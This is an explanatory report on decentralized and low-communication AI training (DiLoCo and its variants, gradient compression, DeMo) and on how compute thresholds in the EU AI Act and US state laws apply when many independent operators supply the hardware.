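# Decentralized and federated AI training, and who answers for the compute

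## What decentralized training is and how compute rules work

In decentralized training, computers belonging to many independent operators train a single AI model together, exchanging data over ordinary internet connections. Nearly all large models are instead trained in one company's data center, where very fast cables link tens of thousands of chips. Since around the start of 2024, a group of startups, most prominently Prime Intellect and Nous Research, has been trying to train models without such a data center. Both have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate that such startups have raised roughly $145 million in venture capital.

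These models are small next to those OpenAI or Google trains, but governments still have a reason to watch them. The European Union and several US states place legal duties on a model's developer once training uses more than a set amount of computation. Such rules are easiest to apply when one company owns the machines and keeps the records. With hundreds of owners, it is much less clear how to add up the computation, who owes the duties, or whether an outsider could check the total.

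### The training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, together with fixed rules for turning those numbers and some input text into a prediction of the next token (a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). Training adjusts the weights until the predictions improve, and it does so in many small, identical steps. The computer takes a batch of text, runs it through the model and compares the predictions with the tokens that really came next. The size of the error is the loss. The computer then works backwards through the model to get the gradient, which has one entry per weight and gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

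new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Practical versions add running averages of past gradients, but the principle is the same. A large run repeats the step many thousands of times.

Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, so developers split the work across many. The most common method is data parallelism. Each of, say, 1,000 chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own slice of the batch. The chips then exchange and average these gradients, and all apply the same update. The copies stay identical, and the result is what one enormous chip would have produced from the whole batch. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with 1,000 poor models, each trained on a thousandth of the data.

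AI training differs from older volunteer computing in how the work can be divided. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, had about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that also trains AI models) at its peak. Its organizers could give each machine a piece of work to finish alone. Ordinary training can't be divided this way because each step depends on the combined result of the previous one.

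Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, determines whether the exchange is quick or impractically slow. Take a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per entry, its gradient comes to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, common in AI data centers, moves that in under half a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs about 27 minutes for every step. Real systems split up the traffic in more sophisticated ways, but the data center link is still 4,000 times faster. When a model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers must also split the model itself into pieces, which exchange data several times within every step.

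Decentralized training at any useful scale therefore depends on methods that exchange data less often or in smaller amounts. Kryś and colleagues report that recent methods often cut synchronization frequency by up to a factor of 500, which could make training possible at typical internet speeds.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

How many parties supply the chips, and in how many places do the chips stand? Kryś and colleagues cross these two questions in a grid:

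| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | "Distributed": OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Hypothetical, no example | Decentralized: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 |

Engineers have long used "distributed" for any run on more than one chip, which now includes every large model, so "multi-site training" is a clearer name for the upper right cell. Here one company trains one model across several distant data centers, mostly because of electricity. By mid-2025 the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and forecasters expected 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much to a single customer. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Analysts think the largest cloud companies could link sites much further apart through "dark fibre",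 the optical cable already lying unused across the United States. Multi-site training changes little for the law as long as the company is honest about its total compute, because one firm still controls the whole run.

The lower right cell changes more. The contributors who supply the hardware can be companies with spare capacity, universities or private individuals, and some networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can join without prior approval. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for runs with no central coordinating entity at all, and they concede that no training protocol had fully reached that state. Under that definition, the cell would be empty. Even their own example, INTELLECT-1, was coordinated by Prime Intellect, the company that set up the run and fixed its model, data and rules. A looser definition fits the existing runs better, requiring only that the hardware have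 many independent owners, whether or not one body coordinates them. It also allows for somebody being in charge, which matters a good deal in law.

Federated learning is not on the grid because it is defined by where the data stays. To protect privacy, each participant, such as a hospital or a phone, keeps its records, trains on them locally, and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. In a typical decentralized run, participants contribute chips and train on text from a common pool. The two approaches can overlap, and Kryś and colleagues see a possible advantage for decentralized methods there, because owners of conversations, car telemetry or CCTV footage hesitate to give them to an AI company but might let a model train on them locally.

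### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, often shortened to FLOPS, measures computing speed.

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To make a prediction from one token, the computer uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards to the gradient takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

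INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, and its training covered 1 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

A single high-end chip that kept up 3 × 10^14 operations per second would need a little over six years for that.

The formula has limits. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token, N has to be the number of weights in use. It also covers just the tokens that someone puts into D, so later rounds of training need their own sum. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe a second method that works from the hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. They advise regulators to demand both figures, since a wide gap between them would be a warning sign. For a decentralized run the two are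 far from equally easy. The coordinator knows N and D from its own plan, while the hardware figure requires usage records from every contributor. (What belongs in the sum in the first place is a dispute of its own.)

### The thresholds in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or proposal imposes duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above it | Status |
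|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10^23 | Model counts as general-purpose if it generates text, images or video | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Frontier model; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same threshold and revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
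| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

The two European figures differ in legal weight. The upper one is in the Act itself, while the lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the Act. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, notes that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper figure. The provider must also evaluate the model, take measures against systemic risk, report incidents and meet cybersecurity duties. A model above the upper figure is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the EU's AI Office can also classify a model below it that way.

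California's law targets catastrophes, which the National Law Review summarizes as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which John Bailey compares with the other two in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

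INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. That is 60 percent of the lowest European threshold, about 1/170 of the systemic-risk threshold, and about 1/1,700 of the American one. To reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a network would have to train something like a 100-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens.

The 10^25 threshold is disputed. The research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above it by June 2025. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise it to 10^26, because the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The threshold has also come up in the American debate over a federal safety law. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that leading models are near 10^27, a hundred times higher, and that large laboratories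 would absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

The objection has some force for a volunteer network, which is unlikely to have a compliance department. California's revenue test partly answers it but leaves a gap, because a network without much revenue could in principle train a model using more than 10^26 operations without being subject to the law's heaviest duties.

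California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in the state's law. The criteria listed on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page include whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Governor Gavin Newsom's office went further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), with recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training. These recommendations are not law. A rule that bound every company would make the exact FLOP count less important, but the regulator would still have to find the companies.

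### Why regulators chose compute, and what many operators disturb

The rules use compute mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger runs reach a lower loss. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but they require a finished model. Developers budget compute before training begins, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer will usually know a model is going to cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main run starts. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold applies to well-funded organizations. A third party such as a cloud provider could potentially check how much compute a customer used without seeing trade secrets.

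Kryś and colleagues add four properties of compute that they take from an earlier paper by Sastry and colleagues (2024). Compute is detectable because a giant cluster is hard to hide, quantifiable because chips and hours can be counted, excludable because a seller can refuse a buyer, and concentrated because few companies own hardware on the necessary scale.

Training compute was already becoming a less reliable proxy for capability before volunteer training runs became a concern. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same FLOP, so models at a fixed compute threshold get stronger each year. Reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers, also makes total FLOP a poorer measure of capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-high. Its reasoning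 training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4o's initial training, yet each FLOP brought far larger gains than more initial training would have. Kryś and colleagues consider this later training particularly well suited to slow connections, so the stage whose effect a FLOP total understates most may also be the easiest to spread among strangers.

Splitting a training run among many independent operators affects the four properties to different degrees. Concentration weakens most, at least in who owns the machines, so the law can no longer rely on whoever trained the model also having controlled the hardware. The run is also harder to detect, since a hundred small sites have no 100-megawatt power connection that would reveal them. The link between compute and money weakens too, because a pool can spend a great deal in total without any single member being rich.

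Advance notice is still possible if a coordinator fixes the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) beforehand. The coordinator can then estimate the training compute as 6ND on the first day, however many contributors join later. This doesn't work when a network keeps training for as long as people supply chips, because nobody has chosen D. Training compute also remains only partly quantifiable, since anyone can do the arithmetic but there may be no single party that holds all the records.

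Excludability holds up best of the four. A permissionless network cannot easily exclude contributors, but a government can still restrict who buys advanced chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain valuable. Methods for training over slow connections change where the chips can be located, but they do not reduce the number of chips a given model needs. A large company can also adopt any improvement the volunteers discover.

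## Training that synchronizes rarely: federated averaging and DiLoCo

Ordinary data-parallel training is impractical for a large model over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) illustrates this with a calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, and a typical household can upload about 60 megabits per second (Mbps).

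number of updates: 14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000

time per update: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

whole run: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 is there because each node must send its gradient and then receive the average. The estimate is crude, and sending 16 bits per entry would halve it to 2,500 years, which is still impractical. By the same arithmetic, a synchronization takes less than ten minutes only if the model has fewer than about 600 million parameters.

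One remedy is to synchronize less often, but then each copy of the model trains alone for a while and drifts away from the others. Federated averaging and the later DiLoCo are methods for combining these copies into one good model.

### From phones to data centers

Brendan McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging in 2017 for federated learning on phones. A server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device takes several training steps before it replies, and the server adopts a weighted average of the returned weights as the new model. Sebastian Stich studied nearly the same procedure, called local SGD, as a way to limit communication. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the plain update rule without running averages. Researchers have invented the idea several times, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston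 and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to 1993.

It isn't obvious that averaging the weights of separately trained copies should give a working model. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compare this averaging with merging fine-tuned versions of one model. Versions that start from the same weights tend to stay in the same low-loss region, so their average is usually a decent model too. Their changes interfere more when there are more versions, or when each trains longer before the merge.

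In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues found that local SGD struggled on large image classifiers, particularly with 16 or more replicas. In most work at the time, replicas synchronized at least every 20 steps, which is too often for a slow connection.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in November 2023. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe two nested loops. Each replica trains by itself in the inner loop, and the replicas combine their results in the outer one. Write w for the shared weights and k for the number of replicas. One round then goes as follows:

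1. Every replica starts from the same weights w.
2. Replica i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using the AdamW optimizer, and ends with weights wᵢ. It communicates with nobody during this time.
3. Replica i computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between where it started and where it ended: Δᵢ = w − wᵢ
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k
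5. The outer step updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum, a rule that carries part of the earlier outer steps forward in a running total b: first b ← 0.9 × b + Δ, then w ← w − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × b)

The next round starts from the new w. A momentum of 0.9 and an outer learning rate of 0.7 worked best in the original experiments.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two replicas finish their inner steps with it at 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average to 0.08. Federated averaging would set the weight to 0.92. In DiLoCo's first round, the momentum b is also 0.08, so the outer step is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.106 and the weight becomes about 0.894, slightly past both replicas' values. If later pseudo-gradients stay similar, b grows and the steps get longer.

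Older methods are special cases of this procedure. With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, step 5 averages the replicas' weights, which is federated averaging. With H = 1 and plain SGD inside, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data-parallel training. Momentum matters in practice, since the model was clearly worse when Douillard and colleagues used plain averaging for the outer step.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, sets the size of each weight's step using two running averages, one of the weight's recent gradients and one of their squares. In DiLoCo each replica keeps its own averages from one round to the next. The DeepMind team also tried synchronizing them, which tripled the traffic without a significant gain. Federated learning on phones usually discards optimizer state because the server picks a new sample of devices each round, and a given phone may not return for a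 long time. DiLoCo's replicas normally take part in every round, so their averages stay useful. If they were reset, AdamW would have to rebuild them from a few noisy batches at the start of each round.

Each replica sends data once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. At H = 500, Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years falls to about ten. Training a model of that size over home connections therefore also requires compression or much better connections, and probably both.

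### The first experiments

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, mostly on the 150-million one. They first trained that model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then took 64,000 steps each, synchronizing every 500 steps, for 128 outer steps. To make the test harder, they sorted the training text into clusters and gave each replica a different kind of text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss; lower is better.

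| Method | Compute and data | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat data-parallel training on the same compute while communicating 500 times less. The comparison may slightly favor DiLoCo, because the team tuned its outer settings but left the inner optimizer unchanged, so the large-batch run may not have had its best learning rate. The bottom row shows that the same number of FLOP gives a better model when one worker performs them sequentially, and Douillard and colleagues say that DiLoCo trades some compute and data efficiency for speed.

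Adding replicas had the same weakness. In these tests each new replica brought its own compute and data, so going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much of both, but it only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

Other results were more encouraging for a network of volunteers. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When the team randomly discarded half of the pseudo-gradients to simulate lost connections, perplexity rose by 2.1 percent. They also varied the number of replicas during a run, and the model's quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was available. These experiments used small models, and the best language models of the time had about a thousand times as many parameters.

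### What an extra replica costs

Charles and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests in 2025. They trained models at seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, and retuned the batch size and learning rates each time. They used the results to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, then trained those too. The replicas synchronized every 30 steps. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so adding replicas divided a fixed amount of work into more parts, which made this a stricter test than the 2023 one.

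The table gives the loss after data-parallel training, and then how far DiLoCo's loss lay above or below it:

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

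DiLoCo with a single replica beats data-parallel training at every model size, even though there is nothing to average, because the outer step itself improves the optimizer. The fairest way to measure the effect of splitting training across replicas is therefore to compare against the one-replica results. The gap shrinks as models grow, and with two replicas it nearly disappears.

These small percentage differences in loss can represent a lot of FLOP, because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Epoch AI concludes from the results that going from 1 to 8 replicas is like dividing the training compute by about 1.5. It extends that rate to estimate that a run with 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times the FLOP of a centralized run to reach the same quality, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. The run's effective compute, meaning the amount of single-cluster training that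 would give an equally good model, would be about a sixth of the compute it used.

The conversion from loss to compute can be checked against the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their runs, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Each model trains on 20N tokens, so its training compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². N therefore grows with the square root of compute, and loss falls as compute to the power −0.049. To cancel the factor M^0.0116, compute has to rise by a factor of M^0.24. That is about 1.6 times the compute for 8 replicas and nearly 9 times for 10,000, so Epoch AI's figure is in the right range but on the low side. A single exponent also leaves out the effect of model size. By the same conversion applied to single rows of the table, going from 1 to 8 replicas takes roughly 2.2 times the compute for the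 smallest model and 1.3 times at 2.4 billion parameters.

Both extrapolations assume that every eightfold increase in replicas carries the same penalty. Horoi and colleagues tested this with far more replicas, up to 128, on a 178-million-parameter model, again with fixed total compute and 30 inner steps. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.881.

| Replicas | 1 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
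| DiLoCo | 2.869 (−0.4%) | 2.950 (+2.4%) | 3.195 (+10.9%) | 3.355 (+16.5%) |
| IsoLoCo, their improved version | 2.842 (−1.4%) | 2.889 (+0.3%) | 3.062 (+6.3%) | 3.160 (+9.7%) |

For plain DiLoCo, going from 1 to 8 replicas raises the loss by 2.8 percent, and going from 8 to 64 raises it by another 8.3 percent. By the rough conversion above, these two steps multiply the compute needed by about 1.8 and 5. At 64 replicas, this small model therefore already needs about nine times the compute, the increase that the fitted formula predicts for 10,000 replicas.

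A larger model would do better, but the improvement is modest. With 64 replicas, the gap behind data-parallel training is 10.9 percent at 178 million parameters and 8.7 percent at 512 million. The small batch each replica processes is probably part of the cause. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 replicas each one saw only about 4,000 tokens per step, or two text sequences, and its gradients were very noisy. Douillard and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that the combined batch is too large to be efficient, but that shrinking it makes the individual replicas unstable. Larger runs can have the same problem. DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, split among 10,000 replicas, would give each about 6,300 tokens.

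IsoLoCo recovers some of the lost performance by changing step 4 of the algorithm. The update to a layer's weights is a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into independent directions. In an averaged pseudo-gradient, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. IsoLoCo sets all the strengths to their mean before the outer step. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest directions. With 8 replicas, doing only that gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.889 for the full method and 2.950 for DiLoCo. Even so, a 9.7 percent higher loss at 128 replicas means a lot of wasted compute, and none of these studies tested thousands of replicas.

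The penalty depends on the number of replicas, not the number of machines. A replica can be a whole cluster with fast internal cables, so ten data centers with 1,000 chips each would incur the penalty for 10 replicas, while 10,000 home computers, each holding its own copy of the model, would incur the penalty for 10,000.

### How long replicas can work alone

The findings on H conflict. Charles and colleagues tried values up to 300 and found that loss rises with H, but less for larger models, which suggests that large models can synchronize quite rarely. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, found the opposite in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with 8 workers of one GPU each. They also simulated what share of its time a GPU would spend computing instead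 of waiting on a 100 Mbps connection.

| Method | Perplexity | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 17.53 | 1% |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 18.65 | 36% |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 22.67 | 74% |
| DiLoCo, H = 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% |

At H = 1,000 the GPUs are busy most of the time, but the model is much worse. In the same study, a long interval did little harm to a 160-million-parameter model but noticeably harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

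Two differences in the set-up probably explain much of this. Charles and colleagues searched for the best outer learning rate at each H and found that it increases with H, while the Pluralis team used 0.7 throughout. The Pluralis run was also short. It processed ten billion tokens in batches of about 524,000, which is about 19,000 steps, so at H = 1,000 the replicas combined their results only 19 times, compared with 128 times in the original DiLoCo experiment. At the same interval, replicas in a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's, with 235,000 steps, would combine their results 235 times. The Pluralis results are a good reason not to copy H = 500 into any run with a slow network, but they don't show that large models inherently need frequent synchronization.

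### Training while the update travels

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak. At each synchronization, every replica sends all its weights at once, and its chips sit idle until the average comes back. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), from Google, makes three changes. First, it divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronizes one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule. Each fragment still gets H inner steps between synchronizations, but the peak load for a 24-layer model falls by a factor of 8. Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend the averaged version into their own when it arrives. Third, they compress the pseudo-gradients to 4-bit numbers before sending them.

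The team compared Streaming DiLoCo with data-parallel training on a 1-billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens. Both reached a loss of 2.45, but data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo 11, about 400 times less. The team estimates that over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the data-parallel run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run 8.75, compared with 6.75 hours on an infinitely fast network. These runs used only two replicas, so they show how to reduce the time spent waiting for communication but don't address the drawbacks of using many replicas.

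Bigger models make it easier to send data without leaving chips idle, because computation per step grows faster than the amount of data to send. In the team's simulations, data-parallel training needs about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second to keep chips busy 95 percent of the time at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo needs between 1 and 5 at all three sizes, which is very little for a data center but about 15 to 80 times a household's 60 Mbps.

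Streaming also reduces the extra memory DiLoCo uses on each chip, which matters to contributors with modest hardware. A data-parallel chip stores the weights and AdamW's two averages. DiLoCo adds a copy of the shared weights and the momentum total, or 66 percent more. Streaming DiLoCo needs these extras for only one fragment at a time, so it can keep the rest in ordinary computer memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this cuts the extra memory on the chip to about 2 percent.

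The overlap causes staleness. An averaged fragment reflects the replicas as they were when they sent it, but they have kept training by the time it arrives. Loss barely changed with delays of up to 10 inner steps, though Douillard and colleagues advise no more than 5, which is a small part of a 100-step round. Several groups have since tried to stretch the overlap to the full round. In *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), each replica keeps two versions of the model and switches between them, training one while the update for the other crosses the network. Every replica applies the same averaged update, and none of the updates is out of date. In tests with up to 500 million parameters and 16 replicas, LACCO reached a lower loss than the other overlapping methods tested.

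The Pluralis method also works in the background, but its replicas never match exactly. In its fastest form, the GPUs never wait at 200 Mbps, whereas DiLoCo's would compute only 53 percent of the time. However, this form raises perplexity from 18.65 to 19.42. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that 8 workers would need 16 weeks to train on a trillion tokens this way, compared with 29 weeks using DiLoCo.

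### Failures, slow machines and mixed chips

All replicas in DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo must reach the same point before the outer step can happen. One crashed or slow machine holds up the rest, and a pool of strangers' computers will always contain one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), published by a Google team in April 2026, presents a version without this common schedule. The replicas, called learners, train continuously at their own speeds. A central program, the synchronizer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. At every step it collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the learners that are ready, weights each contribution by the number of tokens behind it, performs the outer step and sends the fragment back.

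The synchronizer waits only for a quorum, a minimum number of learners that the team usually sets at one. It then allows a grace window of up to one training step so that learners running slightly late can still join. A crashed learner drops out of the average until it returns.

The team tested Decoupled DiLoCo by training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with 8 learners, and simulated the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails about once a year, some chip in such a cluster fails roughly every 26 seconds. In the simulation, data-parallel training that shrinks and regrows around failures spent 58 percent of the cluster's time on useful steps, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo. The resulting models scored almost the same on text benchmarks, averaging 69.7 for data-parallel training and 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo. The experiments used on the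 order of a thousand real chips, so the million-chip figures depend on the failure model.

Mixed hardware more closely resembles a decentralized network. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 8 learners using two types of Google's TPU chips. The slowest ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation.

| Rule for the outer step | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
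|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 8 learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, plus grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The run with the grace window lost no time to slow chips, and its model was about as good as one from a fully synchronized run. Model quality dropped sharply without the window, when the synchronizer usually merged one learner at a time.

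Learners can also join for part of a run. In another test, four learners worked throughout and twelve more came and went, as idle data centers might overnight, with the total compute held fixed. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62 percent of the normal time and data-parallel training in 80 percent. Smaller additions of hardware slowed the data-parallel run, because adding machines to it takes so long. These experiments used at most 16 learners and 9 billion parameters, all on one company's chips, so conditions were fairly orderly for a system meant for a loose network.

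A central synchronizer also needs someone to run it. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) does without one by having each worker average its weights with only one or two randomly chosen partners per round. The partners change every round, so information still spreads through the whole network. This also helps when connections are uneven. With global averaging, a round can take as long as twice the slowest worker's sending time plus the slowest worker's computing time, even if these are different workers. With a single partner, a round takes only as long as the longest combined sending and computing time of any one worker.

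Suppose worker A needs 30 minutes to compute and 1 minute to send, while worker B needs 10 minutes for each. Global averaging takes up to 2 × 10 + 30 = 50 minutes per round, while exchanging with one partner takes 31. Workers with slow connections can also take fewer inner steps, so that all workers finish at about the same time. At 30 inner steps, the pairwise method came close to DiLoCo's quality, and it finished well ahead of DiLoCo when the researchers gave one worker a slow connection.

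In Google's design, every learner reports its token count to the synchronizer at each step, so whoever runs the synchronizer can add up the tokens and work out the training compute, but in a peer-to-peer run no machine needs to hold that total.

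## Sending less data, splitting the model and sharing reinforcement learning

With DiLoCo, replicas synchronize rarely, but each synchronization still sends a value for every weight, and every replica needs enough memory for the whole model. Both are hard for home computers. Compression makes the messages smaller, and splitting the model lets a machine hold only a few of its layers. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, avoids much of the difficulty because most of its work needs little communication.

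### Quantization, sparsification and error feedback

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Training normally uses 16 or 32 bits per number, so a 2-bit version is 8 or 16 times smaller. Prime Intellect's scheme for INTELLECT-1 divides the range of values into equal bins, then sends each number's bin index and a short table of the average value in each bin. Two bits allow four bins, so each number arrives as one of four averages.

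Top-k sparsification sends only the k largest entries of an update. The message must also include each entry's position. Once the values are reduced to 2 bits each, the positions take up most of the message.

Leaving out entries causes a systematic error, because a weight with small but consistent updates might never make the cut. Error feedback corrects this. Each node keeps a buffer of whatever it has not yet sent and adds it to the next update. With C for the compression method, one round is:

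buffer ← buffer + new update

message ← C(buffer)

buffer ← buffer − message

Suppose a node computes the same update for three weights in every round, (1.0, 0.4, 0.1), and may send only one entry.

| Round | Buffer before sending | Message | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.0 for the first weight | 0, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 for the first weight | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
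| 3 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.3 | 1.2 for the second weight | 1.0, 0, 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.0 for the first weight | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |

Without the buffer, the node would send 1.0 for the first weight every round, and the other two would never change. With it, the first weight has received its full 4.0 after four rounds, and the second has received 1.2 out of 1.6. The third weight doesn't change until round 11, when it moves by 1.1 all at once. Late updates are less accurate, since the other weights have changed in the meantime.

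### DeMo and DisTrO

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, propose that each worker in a data-parallel run keep its gradient to itself, along with its own momentum, the running total of past gradients. It sends only a compressed extract of that momentum. DeMo stands for Decoupled Momentum Optimization and comes from Nous Research. One step goes as follows:

1. Each worker shrinks its momentum slightly and adds the new gradient.
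2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 entries and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses for images. The transform rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns.
3. It sends the k largest of each block's 4,096 coefficients.
4. It subtracts a portion of what it sent from its own momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error-feedback buffer and takes no extra memory.
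5. The workers combine all the coefficients, reverse the transform and apply the same update.

Step 4 matters because the largest coefficients change slowly. When the team left it out, workers kept sending the same ones and the model got worse. Subtracting a fifth of the sent values worked better than subtracting all of them.

Peng and colleagues trained models of 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 GPUs. For the smaller model, each GPU sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, or 85 times less. For the larger one, it sent 55 instead of 2,417, or 44 times less. Both models scored slightly higher than their conventionally trained counterparts on all three benchmarks. With only one coefficient per block, the larger model needed 3.4 megabytes per step, but it scored 0.41 on the HellaSwag benchmark, compared with 0.43 for conventional training.

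These figures count only the data a GPU sends. If 64 GPUs exchange their extracts directly, each one also has to download the other 63, about 3.5 gigabytes per step for the larger model. Peng and colleagues also describe a version in which a central server combines the extracts and returns one bit per weight, or roughly 150 megabytes. A slow network would need something like this server, which somebody would have to run.

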